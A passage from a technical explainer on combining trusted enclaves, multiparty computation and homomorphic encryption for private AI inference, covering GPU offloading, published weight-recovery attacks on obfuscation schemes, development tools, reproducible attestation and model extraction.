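During the handover between the enclave and MPC, even the number of selected records can reveal something about the search condition. Wu and colleagues therefore run the matching step several times on randomly chosen parts of the data, so that neither hospital learns the total.

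In a test with two servers and about a million records, a quarter of which matched the search condition, the whole query took 166 seconds. Wu and colleagues report that this was more than 18,752 times faster than cryptography alone. At that ratio, the cryptographic version would have taken about 36 days, so they probably extrapolated its running time.

#### Choosing protection for each secret

The approach also works for simple statistics. Suppose an insurer wants to know the average number of patients per hospital with a certain disease, across many hospitals. Each hospital's number is secret, and the insurer may also want to hide which disease it is asking about.

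Each secret can have a different kind of protection, as de Laage, Yuhala and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Secure Aggregation by Combining Cryptography and Trusted Execution Environments*, explain:

- **The hospitals' numbers** can go to an enclave at the insurer, which adds them up. Alternatively, the hospitals can encrypt them with a form of homomorphic encryption (HE) that requires several parties to cooperate in decrypting the total.
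- **The insurer's question** can go to an enclave at each hospital. Alternatively, each hospital can prepare answers to a list of possible questions, and the insurer can collect one through oblivious transfer without revealing which.

De Laage and colleagues tested six combinations with 150 data providers, each with 10,000 values.

| Protection for the question | Protection for the providers' numbers | Time |
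|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.19 seconds |
| None (public question) | Enclave | 0.20 seconds |
| None (public question) | HE | 8.4 seconds |
| Enclaves | Enclave | 3.2 seconds |
| Oblivious transfer | Enclave | 11.4 seconds |
| Enclaves | HE | 12.7 seconds |
| Oblivious transfer | HE | 34.3 seconds |

The hospitals have the most to lose from a broken enclave at the insurer, so they should decide how to protect their numbers. For the same reason, the insurer should decide how to protect its question. If the hospitals insist on HE but the insurer accepts enclaves, the query takes 12.7 seconds, compared with 34.3 seconds using cryptography for both.

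Some hospitals could handle the question with enclaves while others use oblivious transfer, and the insurer would combine the results. De Laage and colleagues describe this arrangement but did not measure how long it takes.

The insurer and all 150 providers ran as programs on one server, so the times leave out the effect of distance. Even there, sending data took most of the time. An encrypted number takes up 386 kilobytes under HE, compared with four bytes unencrypted, so a slow connection would widen the gap. De Laage and colleagues also assume semi-honest parties and leave side channels out of their threat model.

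The designs differ in what survives if a single method breaks every enclave.

| Design | An attacker breaks one enclave | One method breaks every enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies in three enclaves | Weights and scans exposed; the other answers reveal a false diagnosis | Weights and scans exposed; false diagnoses go unnoticed |
| Signal's SVR3 | No keys exposed | The attacker can try every PIN, so the keys are at risk |
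| TeeDAO | No secrets exposed | All stored secrets exposed; false results possible |
| Wu and colleagues | One hospital learns the researcher's question | The question is exposed, but MPC still protects the records |
| De Laage and colleagues, enclaves for the question and HE for the numbers | One provider learns the insurer's question | The question is exposed, but HE still protects the numbers |

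The last two designs are the most robust because they protect the most sensitive data with cryptography alone, which is practical for adding numbers or matching records.

### Distance and large models

Splitting a secret among different companies and countries makes it harder for one insider or government to obtain it. But distance slows MPC down. Exchanging 1,000 rounds of messages takes 80 seconds when each round trip takes 80 milliseconds, but would take about 0.06 seconds at the speeds in Xu and colleagues' tests.

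Xu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which MPC needs large and diverse committees for security, but every extra member adds communication. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the machines close together but under separate control, which would protect against a dishonest employee at one company, but not against a government with authority over the whole region.

Large language models are still too slow for practical use with this approach. The three-machine system PUMA needs about eight hours to produce a 100-token answer, and if TeeDAO's enclaves added 18%, the total would be more than nine hours. PUMA also assumes semi-honest machines, so TeeDAO's protection against malicious members would add more time. Xu and colleagues did not test a large model.

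A network that runs large models today can still use several enclaves in two ways. It can split the keys to the stored weights among them, though one enclave must hold the complete weights when the model runs. Or, if the weights are public and the user's question is not sensitive, it can run full copies on several hosts and compare the answers, since the extra hosts then have no secret to leak.

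## Can an enclave safely hand its arithmetic to an ordinary GPU?

An enclave can keep a scan secret while an ordinary GPU does most of the arithmetic, as long as the enclave masks every input with fresh random numbers. The fast methods that also hide the model's weights are much weaker, and researchers broke several of them in 2026.

Designers try to hand an enclave's arithmetic to an ordinary GPU because large models need GPUs, and many hosts own GPUs without an enclave mode. Lin and colleagues note that commercial clusters often mix older chips of several kinds. Running the whole model in a CPU enclave instead is slow because CPUs are poor at multiplying large matrices. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, give speeds of about 1.2 trillion operations per second for a server CPU and over 145 trillion for an NVIDIA H20 GPU.

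The work is easy to divide, however, because activation functions and other non-linear steps take little time. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured them at about 1.5% of the computation for VGG16, an image classifier. Their system, one of the earliest of its kind, keeps those steps in an enclave and sends the multiplications to a GPU in the same machine.

### Hiding the scan

Suppose one layer of the company's model takes two pixels, 7 and 2, and produces two outputs. The weights are 5 and 3 for the first output, and 1 and 4 for the second. The correct outputs are therefore 7 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 41 and 7 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 15. The enclave can get them from the GPU like this:

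1. Before the scan arrives, the enclave picks a random mask, 20 and 50, and works out what the layer would do to it: 20 × 5 + 50 × 3 = 250 and 20 × 1 + 50 × 4 = 220.
2. When the scan arrives, the enclave adds the mask to the pixels and sends the GPU 27 and 52.
3. The GPU multiplies these by the weights and returns 291 and 235.
4. The enclave subtracts 250 and 220, which leaves 41 and 15.
5. The enclave applies the activation function and starts the next layer with a new mask.

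With x for the input, m for the mask and W for the weights, this is (x + m)W − mW = xW. It works only for linear steps, so the activation function has to stay in the enclave. As with secret shares, the numbers used in practice wrap around, so nothing about the pixel can be inferred from the 27. Wrapping requires whole numbers, and rounding the weights and inputs lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers by less than 0.5%.

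The enclave has to do step 1 itself, because the host could read the mask from the GPU. This step takes as much arithmetic as the GPU later saves the enclave, so the method only moves the slow work to quiet periods, like the offline phase of multiparty computation. Tramèr and Boneh recommend it for data that arrive irregularly. It would suit a hospital that sends scans only during the day, but a host that is busy around the clock would run out of masks.

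### Checking the GPU's answer

The host might also make the GPU return false numbers. Slalom guards against this with Rusins Freivalds's 1977 check, which tests a matrix product without recomputing it.

The enclave first picks a secret random number for each output, say 2 and 9. It then combines each pixel's weights in those proportions, which gives 5 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 19 for the first pixel and 3 × 2 + 4 × 9 = 42 for the second. Once it has unmasked the GPU's answers, it compares two sums:

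- The outputs give 41 × 2 + 15 × 9 = 217.
- The pixels give 7 × 19 + 2 × 42 = 217.

If the first output were 42 instead of 41, the first sum would be 219. To pass the check with wrong outputs, the host would need errors that cancel out when multiplied by 2 and 9 and added together, but it doesn't know those numbers. If each secret number can take n values, the host's chance of passing is at most 1 in n, and the enclave can lower it by repeating the check with new secret numbers.

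For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the multiplication takes about 17 million steps and the check about 8,000. The enclave can reuse the check's secret numbers for every scan because they never leave it. It needs a new mask each time, however, because the mask leaves the enclave combined with the data.

Compared with running everything in an SGX enclave, Tramèr and Boneh processed 6 to 20 times as many images in the same time when the enclave only checked the GPU's results, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also masked the data it sent to the GPU. The second range leaves out the time spent preparing the masks.

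Language models fit this scheme less well because they compare every token with all the earlier ones. For a 6,000-token prompt, each comparison table has up to 36 million entries, and the GPU has to send these tables to the enclave for the non-linear steps. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 10,000-token answers, the straightforward split was slower than running the whole model in a TDX enclave.

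Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer of the 0G network, leave the whole comparison on the GPU and have the enclave check the results. They use a version of Freivalds' check that tolerates small rounding differences. That check can't handle exponentials, so for those they use the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents (e² × e³ = e⁵). The enclave raises many results to secret powers so that errors don't cancel, multiplies them together, and compares the logarithm of the product with the sum it expects. For 10,000-token answers, this was 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as using the enclave alone.

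However, the design protects only integrity. The host can read both the prompt and the weights, so the design suits a network that has to prove it ran the right public model on a prompt that isn't sensitive.

### Disguising the weights

Slalom also leaves the weights readable on the GPU. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for a server that owns its model or runs a public one. If the company, the hospital and the host are separate parties, the host can copy the company's weights.

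The enclave can't hide the weights the way it hides the scan. It could add a matrix of random numbers, R, to the weights, but it would then need xR to correct the result, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Computing xR takes as much work as computing xW, and the enclave can't do this in advance because it doesn't have the scan yet.

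Designers therefore use disguises that take little computation to undo. The enclave may shuffle the columns of the weight matrix, multiply each column by a secret number, alter a small share of the entries, or add a matrix with a simple structure. Most of these schemes change the secrets every few rounds.

In the example, the enclave could double the first output's weights (5 and 3), multiply the second output's weights (1 and 4) by ten, and swap the two columns. The GPU would then hold 10 and 40 in the first column and 10 and 6 in the second. To recover the outputs, the enclave would divide the GPU's first answer by ten and its second by two, then swap them back.

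But 10 and 6 are still in the ratio of 5 to 3. Suppose the company made its model by fine-tuning a public one, which usually changes the weights only a little. If the public model has a column with 5 and 2.9 and another with 1.1 and 4, the host can match each disguised column to its public counterpart by comparing the ratios.

Zhou and colleagues showed that several recent schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, share this weakness. Their attack lines up several disguised copies of the weights, removes the structure that the copies share and repairs the rest by training on a small number of the model's answers. The stolen model performs about as well as the original. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) described a different attack on ArrowCloak a month earlier.

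Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the rows and columns. With it, a stolen copy was on average no better than one a thief could train just by querying the model. They tested this disguise only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

### Why reused noise fails

The attack by Zhou and colleagues needs a public model to compare with, so it wouldn't work on a model the company had trained from scratch. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a flaw that doesn't depend on one.

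One study examined designs that protect the weights with a secret shuffle and mask the data so that the host can't work out the shuffle. For one large matrix in each layer of Llama 3 8B, calculating the effect of a fresh mask takes about 59 million multiplications per token. In the study's SGX enclave, the first token of an answer took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.6 seconds with a shortcut. The enclave code used a single thread, so better software would probably reduce the gap.

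The enclave can save work by preparing a small set of masks, such as ten, and mixing them in random proportions to make each new mask. It already knows the effect of each original mask, so it can work out the effect of any mixture with little computation.

The problem is easiest to see with one stored mask, the 20 and 50 from before, used in random multiples. The GPU might receive 7 + 20 = 27 and 2 + 50 = 52 on one occasion, and 7 + 60 = 67 and 2 + 150 = 152 on another. The second part of the mask is always 2.5 times the first, so the host can subtract 2.5 times the first number from the second:

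- 52 − 2.5 × 27 = −15.5
- 152 − 2.5 × 67 = −15.5

The mask cancels out, leaving −15.5, which is what the real pixels give (2 − 2.5 × 7). The same method works with ten stored masks, but the host needs to see a few more messages.

Saini and colleagues used this flaw to recover the secret shuffles, and with them the exact weights. The attack took about 6 minutes for a layer of the 8-billion-parameter model and 101 minutes for a layer of Llama 3.1 405B. The stolen copy of the smaller model was exactly as accurate as the original and ran 13 times faster because it no longer needed the enclave. Storing more masks, or mixing a random selection of them, only delayed the attack.

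They also got past the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP. These systems hide test inputs with known answers among the real data, but they build the test inputs from a fixed set of components. A host can learn to recognise the test inputs, process them correctly and falsify the results for everything else. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because its secret numbers never reach the GPU.

Saini and colleagues assumed that the enclave itself was perfect. Better hardware therefore wouldn't fix the flaw, but using each mask only once would.

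### SpliTEE

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adapts Slalom's approach to language models. It prepares masks in advance and uses each one only once, but replaces Slalom's exact masks with differentially private noise. Differential privacy limits how much a released value can reveal about any one item, here one token of the prompt. The limit is called ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

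In their setting, the model owner is also the host and already has the weights, so the system only has to hide the user's prompt. They assume that the enclave is secure and the GPU is semi-honest, so they leave out Freivalds' check, and the system would not detect a false answer from the GPU.

Noise of this kind doesn't need whole numbers, so the model can keep its usual floating-point arithmetic and avoid Slalom's rounding. But adding the noise and then subtracting it loses some of the real value's digits, and larger noise loses more. For example, if a computer keeps seven digits, adding 1,000,000 to 1.234567 gives 1,000,001, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 1.

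Batan Arachchige and colleagues measured this loss on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by comparing the 200-token answers to 100 prompts with the answers from an unprotected GPU.

| Protection | Identical answers | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with ε of about 0.08 | 10% | 95.6% |
| Noise with ε = 1 | 84% | 99.7% |
| Noise with ε = 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Slalom's masks, adapted to language models | 0% | 93.1% |

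On average, their system took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, while running the whole model in a TDX enclave took 14 times as long. It was up to 43% faster than the adapted version of Slalom. With Qwen3-4B, an 800-token answer took up to 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 seconds in the enclave.

One privacy test used a language model trained to rebuild prompts from the data that the GPU receives. Without noise, about 72% of the tokens in the rebuilt prompts appeared in the originals. With noise at ε = 1, this fell to 13%, less than the 22% overlap between two unrelated prompts. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000.

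The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than ε = 1 suggests because it covers one token in one operation. The enclave sends data to the GPU several times in each of the model's 28 layers. Under the rule Batan Arachchige and colleagues use to add up privacy losses, one pass over a 100-token prompt brings the total ε to roughly 100, which guarantees almost nothing. They acknowledge that they don't count the repeated operations, because counting them would require an overwhelming amount of noise. The evidence for the system's privacy is therefore mostly that their attack failed, and they accept that a stronger one may exist.

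Storage is another limit, because the enclave needs prepared corrections for every operation it sends out, for every token of the answer. In the Llama model, the corrections for just three of these operations take up about 2.3 megabytes per token, or nearly 2 gigabytes for an 800-token answer.

### Compared with a GPU that has its own enclave

A GPU in protected mode loses between a few percent and a third of its speed, far less than the 8.4-fold slowdown of SpliTEE. It also hides the weights from the host, which makes it the better choice for a company, a hospital and a host that don't trust one another.

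| Design | What the host can read | Somebody breaks the enclave | The host deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh masks with Freivalds' check | Weights | Scans exposed; forged diagnoses possible | The check catches false results |
| Differentially private noise | Weights | Scans exposed; forged diagnoses possible | False diagnosis without warning |
| Checks without masks | Weights and scans | Forged diagnoses possible | The check catches false results |
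| Disguised weights | Weights, if the disguise fails; scans too in some designs | Weights and scans exposed | Depends on the check; the host can evade some of them |
| Protected GPU | Nothing | Weights and scans exposed; forged diagnoses possible | Attestation reveals altered code |

Masking removes the need to trust the GPU, so a forged GPU attestation makes no difference. But the CPU enclave still holds the scan and the masks, so a host that breaks the enclave with a memory interposer can read the scan under either design.

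Masking still makes sense when only the data are secret and the available GPUs have no enclave mode. The weights may not need to be secret because they are public or because the company runs its own servers. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a cluster with both H200 GPUs, which have an enclave mode, and cheaper L40S GPUs, which don't. Using only the H200s would limit how many requests the cluster could handle. GELO therefore keeps most of the model in enclaves and sends some of the largest multiplications to the L40S GPUs, after scrambling the data with a new secret transformation for each batch.

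A data owner that already has the weights can even do without an enclave. In Lin and colleagues' system, AloePri, the hospital would scramble a public model itself, upload it to the host and send prompts scrambled to match. On DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, scrambling reduced accuracy by at most 3.5%, and the model ran about as fast as the unprotected version. The attacks Lin and colleagues tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. However, the hospital uses the same secret scrambling of the vocabulary for every prompt. AloePri adds noise to the weights to hide that secret, but a host that stores every prompt can keep looking for patterns.

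## How hard are these combinations to program and maintain?

A developer can often move an existing program into an enclave by repackaging it, but homomorphic encryption (HE) and multiparty computation (MPC) usually require rewriting it. A hybrid design needs both kinds of code and a safe way to pass data between them. After launch, both owners have to check each new version of the enclave program before trusting it with their secrets.

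### One comparison in three settings

Suppose the company offers a quick model and a detailed one that takes ten times as long. The quick model scores each scan from 0 to 100. If the score is above 70, the program runs the detailed model and returns its score instead.

In an enclave, a programmer can use an ordinary "if" statement to run a second model only on suspicious scans. This gives the right answer, but the host can tell from the running time which patients have suspicious scans. A careful programmer would avoid this leak by running both models on every scan.

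With HE, the host has to run both models, because it cannot read the score that decides between them. The program turns the comparison into a hidden number, m, which is 1 if the score is above 70 and 0 otherwise, and calculates

answer = m × detailed + (1 − m) × quick.

Suppose a program runs a quick model on each scan and uses a detailed model's score instead when the quick score is above 70. If the quick model gives 83 and the detailed one 91, the encrypted program computes 1 × 91 + 0 × 83 = 91, where the 1 and 0 record that 83 is above 70. If the quick model takes one minute per scan, the detailed one takes ten, and 25 of 500 scans score above 70, an ordinary program would need 500 + 250 = 750 minutes. The encrypted program can't see which scans those are, so it runs both models on all of them, which takes 5,500 minutes even before the slowdown from the encryption.

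The host also has to compute m without seeing the score. Under the CKKS scheme, this takes a polynomial that imitates a comparison. One that works is

f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³,

applied several times. The program subtracts 70 from the score and divides by 100, so 83 becomes 0.13. Each round then pushes positive numbers towards 1 and negative ones towards −1: 0.13 becomes 0.19, 0.29, 0.42, 0.59, 0.78, 0.94 and 0.99. Adding 1 and halving the result gives an m of almost exactly 1.

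Each round uses at least two successive multiplications, so seven rounds use at least 14. Kanpak and Unat's GPT-2 system can do only 13 before it has to bootstrap. Separating a score of 71 from 70 is harder and takes 13 rounds to reach 0.98. The polynomial also fails on numbers outside its range. For example, f(3) is −9, so a large positive number turns negative.

Other HE schemes, such as TFHE, work on bits or small whole numbers and can compare them exactly. During a bootstrap, the host looks up the score in a table that holds 0 for scores up to 70 and 1 for higher scores. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025) explain in *FHEON* that TFHE is slow for large models because, unlike CKKS, it cannot process many numbers in parallel.

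In MPC, the hosts have to exchange messages to compare numbers, about a kilobyte for two 32-bit numbers with a garbled circuit. They then use the same formula to choose between the two answers. *Secure Branching Without if* shows how Sequre, an MPC toolkit, finds the larger of two secret numbers this way. The hosts could save time by revealing m and running only the model they need, but they would then learn which patients have suspicious scans.

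Loops cause the same problem. Arcium, whose network runs MPC programs, gives the example of a loop that counts from a secret number up to 100. It runs 90 times if the secret is 10 and once if it is 99, so the running time would reveal the secret. Arcium therefore bans such loops in its programming language, along with lists of unknown length.

A hybrid could send the encrypted score to an enclave, which would decrypt it, make the comparison in ordinary code and return m encrypted. This replaces the polynomial with one line of code, but the enclave needs the decryption key, and the host still has to run both models.

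### Tools for each side

Intel's original development kit for SGX enclaves requires developers to split a program into trusted and untrusted parts. Library operating systems such as Gramine and Occlum avoid this by supplying the Linux functions a program expects, so it can run in an enclave unmodified, according to *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025). Protected virtual machines instead hold a complete operating system.

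Splitting a program by hand leaves room for mistakes. Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Trust Is Insecure*, examined 241 open-source projects that use SGX or ARM's TrustZone, a similar technology common in phones and small devices. Developers usually protected only the critical parts of an application, such as encryption. About a third of the projects reimplemented cryptographic functions instead of using the official ones, and a quarter had insecure code, such as passwords or keys written into the program. One router's encryption code gave correct results but looked up values in a pattern that depended on the secret key, so the key could leak through a side channel.

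HE tools are designed to hide the cryptography from the developer. Concrete, a compiler from the company Zama, turns a Python function into an HE program. According to Zama's *Compatibility*, the function may not contain "if" or "while" statements that depend on encrypted values, inputs or outputs with decimal fractions, or encrypted numbers above a certain size. Sunscreen, another HE compiler, also rejects "if" statements and instead offers a function that selects between two values.

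FHEON provides ready-made neural-network layers for CKKS, and a developer can import weights from a model trained with standard software. It replaces the ReLU activation function with a degree-59 polynomial. The developer still has to choose a scaling factor that keeps every number within the polynomial's range and decide where to bootstrap. Njungle and colleagues decided this separately for each model by watching how the noise grew, and bootstrapped before every ReLU except the first two.

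On a desktop processor, FHEON classified a small image with ResNet-20 in 403 seconds, and accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.2%. The deeper VGG-16 took 37 minutes per image, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.8%. The encrypted VGG-16 ran on only 120 test images, so that drop could be due to chance.

*HEIR* (Ali, Choi et al., 2025) presents a common compiler for all the mainstream HE schemes, partly because developers find it hard to combine optimisations from separate tools. *TFHE-Coder* (2025) tested whether language models could write TFHE programs using the compiler's error messages. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so using them this way may now make programming easier than a new compiler would. But a compiler's error messages won't show that a program leaks a secret through its running time.

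MP-SPDZ lets a developer write an MPC computation once and run it under many protocols. The developer has to replace any "if" on a secret value with a selection function, as MP-SPDZ's *Troubleshooting* explains. Other problems are harder to notice. The default number format holds values only up to about 16,000, and larger ones give wrong results. MP-SPDZ also rounds randomly by default, so two runs of the same program can give slightly different answers.

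Developers also have to choose a protocol. *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) used MP-SPDZ to compare 25 protocols on comparisons, sorting, inner products and matrix multiplication, and no protocol was best in every case. Among those that withstand a malicious majority, Tinier was fastest at comparisons and sorting, and LowGear at matrix multiplication. A neural network needs both comparisons and matrix multiplication, so its developer has to either use one protocol that is slower at one of them or convert the data between protocols.

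### One language for enclaves and HE

A program written for an enclave won't run under HE, so a developer who wants both options normally maintains two versions. *Towards a DSL for hybrid secure computation* (de Laage, 2025) proposes a small programming language to avoid this. The same program runs either in an Occlum enclave or under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), depending on what the machine supports.

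The language includes arithmetic, lists and loops over lists of known length. HE's limits apply even when the program runs in an enclave:

- An "if" can only choose between two expressions, so a branch cannot contain a sequence of steps.
- Loops cannot depend on encrypted values.
- The sizes of lists stay visible to the host. Padding them to a fixed length would hide this but would take more memory.

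The example program calculates the covariance of two lists, which measures how much they rise and fall together. It finds each list's mean, subtracts the means from the values, multiplies the results in pairs and averages the products. The enclave version ran about as fast as the unprotected program, while the FHE version was much slower.

This is an early result from one short program, and de Laage leaves timings of the individual operations to future work. Covariance is an easy test because it needs no comparisons and its loops run a known number of times. The language runs the entire program either in an enclave or under HE, so it would help a company that has enclaves in some places but not in others, but it wouldn't split a neural network between the two. It also assumes that the software running the program runs it correctly, so it does not protect against a malicious host.

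### Choosing a framework with Prismo

*Prismo* (Njungle, Jahns and colleagues, 2025) surveys 74 frameworks for private machine learning, including 14 hybrids, and comes with a website that recommends one for a given task. Only 32 of the 74 are open source, and only 13 protect against malicious parties.

The user chooses features such as the type of model and the threat model. Prismo then gives each matching framework up to one point on each of six factors and multiplies the points by weights that the user can change:

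- protection against malicious parties
- privacy of the model and the data
- published accuracy
- accuracy that Njungle and colleagues could reproduce
- open-source code
- support for training as well as inference

One test required open-source software that runs image models with semi-honest parties. With every scoring weight set to 0.5, the MPC framework ABY3 came first with about 3.0, and the HE framework PyHENet scored 2.9. ABY3 scored higher because it can also protect against malicious parties.

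The scoring does not suit a company, a hospital and a host that don't trust one another. A framework that protects only the data or only the model gets half a point for privacy, and one that can't train gets half a point for training. With the default weighting, a framework that exposes the company's model but supports training therefore ties with one that hides the model but only runs inference. These three parties need both the data and the model hidden, however convenient a framework is.

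Prismo also leaves speed, memory and network traffic out of the score. It displays these figures, but Njungle and colleagues found no fair way to compare them across different models and machines. A developer could use the site to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to test the candidates on the real model and network.

### The extra work in a hybrid

The developer of a hybrid first has to decide which code belongs in the enclave. Every enclave function that the host can call is a possible point of attack. Liu and Zhang's enclave, for example, decrypts whatever the host labels as a diagnosis, so a host with an accomplice could use it to steal model weights. The weakness is in the connection between the HE and the enclave rather than in either one, and no standard library supplies that connection.

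The parts also store numbers differently. Enclave code usually uses floating-point numbers, which cover a wide range. CKKS gives approximate results, Concrete takes whole numbers, and MPC typically uses a fixed number of decimal places. A value of 20,000 fits easily in an enclave's format but would overflow MP-SPDZ's default one. Rounding also makes cheating harder to detect, because an honest MPC result may not exactly match an enclave's.

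Even within MPC, multiplication is most efficient on whole numbers, while comparison is often most efficient on bits. De Viti and colleagues describe a way to convert between the two using a hidden random number that the hosts hold in both forms. If the hidden number to convert is 5 and the random number is 9, the hosts add them and reveal the total, 14. Because real shares wrap around, the hosts can't learn anything about the 5 from this total. They then subtract the hidden bits of 9 from 14 to get shares of the bits of 5. Each conversion uses up a fresh random number.

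Combining an enclave with HE also means managing two sets of keys. The owners release ordinary keys to the enclave, while HE has its own keys, including evaluation keys that depend on the program. In a typical Concrete deployment, according to Zama, the user's software gets the compiled program's requirements from the server and generates matching keys. FHEON determines the keys from the size and shape of each layer, so a new model design may require the hospital to generate and upload new ones.

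Finally, proving each part secure does not prove the whole system secure. For example, the proof for an MPC protocol may depend on nobody seeing the random masks, but the enclave that generates them runs on one of the hosts. The developer has to define what an attacker gains by both breaking the enclave and controlling a host, then show that the combined system still protects the secrets.

### Making attestation mean something

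The hospital can match an attested fingerprint to audited source code only if the build is reproducible. Even one differing byte changes the fingerprint, for example when the compiler records the build time.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, checked 115 enclave projects and could reproduce only ten, three of them with the developers' help. For 88 projects, the source code or an official fingerprint was missing. Microsoft's CCF framework matched only after its developers revealed the folder they had compiled it in. Gramine, which many other projects build on, matched only on an older version of Linux than its documentation specified.

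Some projects are designed in a way that prevents outsiders from reproducing their builds. Secret Network signs its SGX program with a private key, and the signature affects the program's fingerprint, so outsiders cannot confirm which code the network runs. Rebuilding its newer software for AMD's protected virtual machines did produce a matching fingerprint. On Intel TDX, only two of the five fingerprints matched.

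Projects were more often reproducible when they used build tools that fix the exact version of every component. Among commercial projects, three of the seven that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto were reproducible, compared with 5% of those with no identifiable build tool. Large systems can also be reproducible, as were four of 14 commercial SEV-SNP projects, compared with six of 65 for SGX. However, one developer told Wilde and colleagues that the amount of code in a protected virtual machine makes reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee".

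The main obstacle to reproducibility seems to be that few developers prioritize it. Of 12 SGX developers interviewed, only one treated it as a priority. Another team had assigned an employee to it for five or six weeks, which is a modest effort for a company whose product depends on attestation.

A company may also want to keep its code secret. In an attestable build, an enclave compiles the program and signs a statement that links a hash of the source code to the fingerprint of the compiled program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses this to keep both the source code and the compiled program from the hospital. The build statement also depends on the hardware, so a host with a stolen attestation key could forge it too. Somebody also has to verify the enclave that does the compiling, and *Kettle* (2026) has users do this with a reproducible build.

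Hybrids with several enclaves have a further problem when two enclaves, A and B, have to check each other. Each needs the other's fingerprint, but writing B's fingerprint into A's code changes A's fingerprint, which B has to know. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) solves this by having each enclave reconstruct the other's source code, compile it and calculate the fingerprint while running. This works only if the builds are reproducible. A simpler solution is to accept any program that a particular developer has signed, but then both owners have to trust that developer.

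### Updates and revoked hardware

Every change to the enclave program gives it a new fingerprint, so both owners must audit and approve the change. Urgent fixes are awkward. A developer told Wilde and colleagues that publishing the corrected source code shows attackers the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

Firmware also needs updates. When Intel fixes a flaw and changes what attestation accepts as up to date, the model and data owners have to decide whether to reject machines without the update immediately. Rejecting them may remove many hosts from a decentralised network, while a grace period leaves secrets on machines with a known flaw.

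They also have to replace any keys that a flawed enclave held. If one of them was the HE secret key, the company has to re-encrypt its weights under a new key.

Models change as well. Mo and colleagues note that models need retraining as new kinds of data appear, often only in their last layers. The work this creates depends on the design:

| Design | What the company does when the weights change |
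|---|---|
| Enclave alone | Encrypts the new file with an ordinary key |
| HE with weights the host can read | Sends the new weights and checks that the numbers still fit the polynomials |
| HE with encrypted weights | Encrypts every changed weight under HE and uploads it |
| MPC | Sends each host a new share, hidden with a new mask |

Encrypted weights are by far the most work to update. Llama-3-8B would occupy about 224 terabytes as HE ciphertexts, which would take three weeks to upload at 1 Gbps. If the company retrained only the last of the model's 32 layers, the upload would take about 16 hours. In every design, the hospital should test the new model before relying on it, because its earlier tests covered the old weights.

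### How small should the enclave be?

A small enclave leaves less code to trust. Otak's enclaves need only 1,300 lines, while a protected virtual machine contains an operating system that neither owner could read in full. But a small enclave requires more custom code, and the mistakes that Niu and colleagues found suggest that handwritten security code is a risk. A bug in custom code may be more dangerous than one in a widely used library.

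The decision also depends on how often the code changes. An enclave that only generates random numbers or releases keys can stay the same for years, so the owners can audit it closely once. Software for running language models changes often, and splitting it up again for every release would take a lot of work. A small team would probably spend its time better putting that software in a protected virtual machine with a reproducible build, even though the owners would have to trust much more code.

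## What stays exposed when the combination works as designed?

Secure computation hides the intermediate steps, but the hospital must still receive a diagnosis, which depends on the company's weights and on the records used to train them. Someone who collects enough diagnoses can learn about both the weights and the records, even if no enclave is breached and no hosts collude. Message lengths and running times also stay visible. The secrecy that protects patients' scans also makes misuse of the model hard to detect.

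### Copying a model through its answers

Rebuilding a model from its answers is called model extraction. In the GPU example, the layer's first output has weights of 5 and 3. A customer who sends pixels of 1 and 0 gets back 5, and the same customer sending 0 and 1 gets back 3, so two queries reveal both weights. For any model that only multiplies its n inputs by weights and adds a constant, n + 1 queries are enough to recover the whole model.

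The activation functions between layers make it harder to solve for a neural network's weights from its answers. A thief usually trains a new model to imitate the answers instead, and the copy can compete with the original without having the same weights. This attack remains possible even if the weights are perfectly protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want a confidential service to defend against outsiders who try to extract the model as well as against the host.

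The company has several defences, all of which cost something:

- **Shorter answers.** A yes-or-no diagnosis carries at most one bit. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 128 billion bits, so an exact copy of arbitrary weights would need at least that many answers. An imitation needs far fewer, and a language model can't shorten its answers this way.
- **Noise.** The enclave can add a small random error to each score. A thief who repeats a query 100 times and averages the answers cuts the error to a tenth, so the enclave should give repeated queries the same error. The hospital also gets less accurate scores.
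- **Query limits.** The enclave can count queries, as Signal's enclaves count PIN attempts, but an anonymous customer can open many accounts.
- **Pricing.** Suppose a good imitation takes a million answers. At one cent each, the thief pays $10,000. If the model is worth $5 million, the company would have to charge $5 per scan to make copying pointless, and a hospital with 500 scans a day would pay $2,500 a day.

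Pricing is even weaker in a decentralised network, because a host can pose as a customer and get part of its own payment back. The company also can't look for suspicious customers, since it never sees the queries. An enclave could check that each input resembles a real scan, but under homomorphic encryption (HE) or multiparty computation (MPC) that check would have to run on hidden data.

### What answers reveal about other people's data

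A model is often more confident about examples it saw in training. In membership inference, an attacker uses this to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the company trained its model on patients from an HIV clinic, correctly inferring that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

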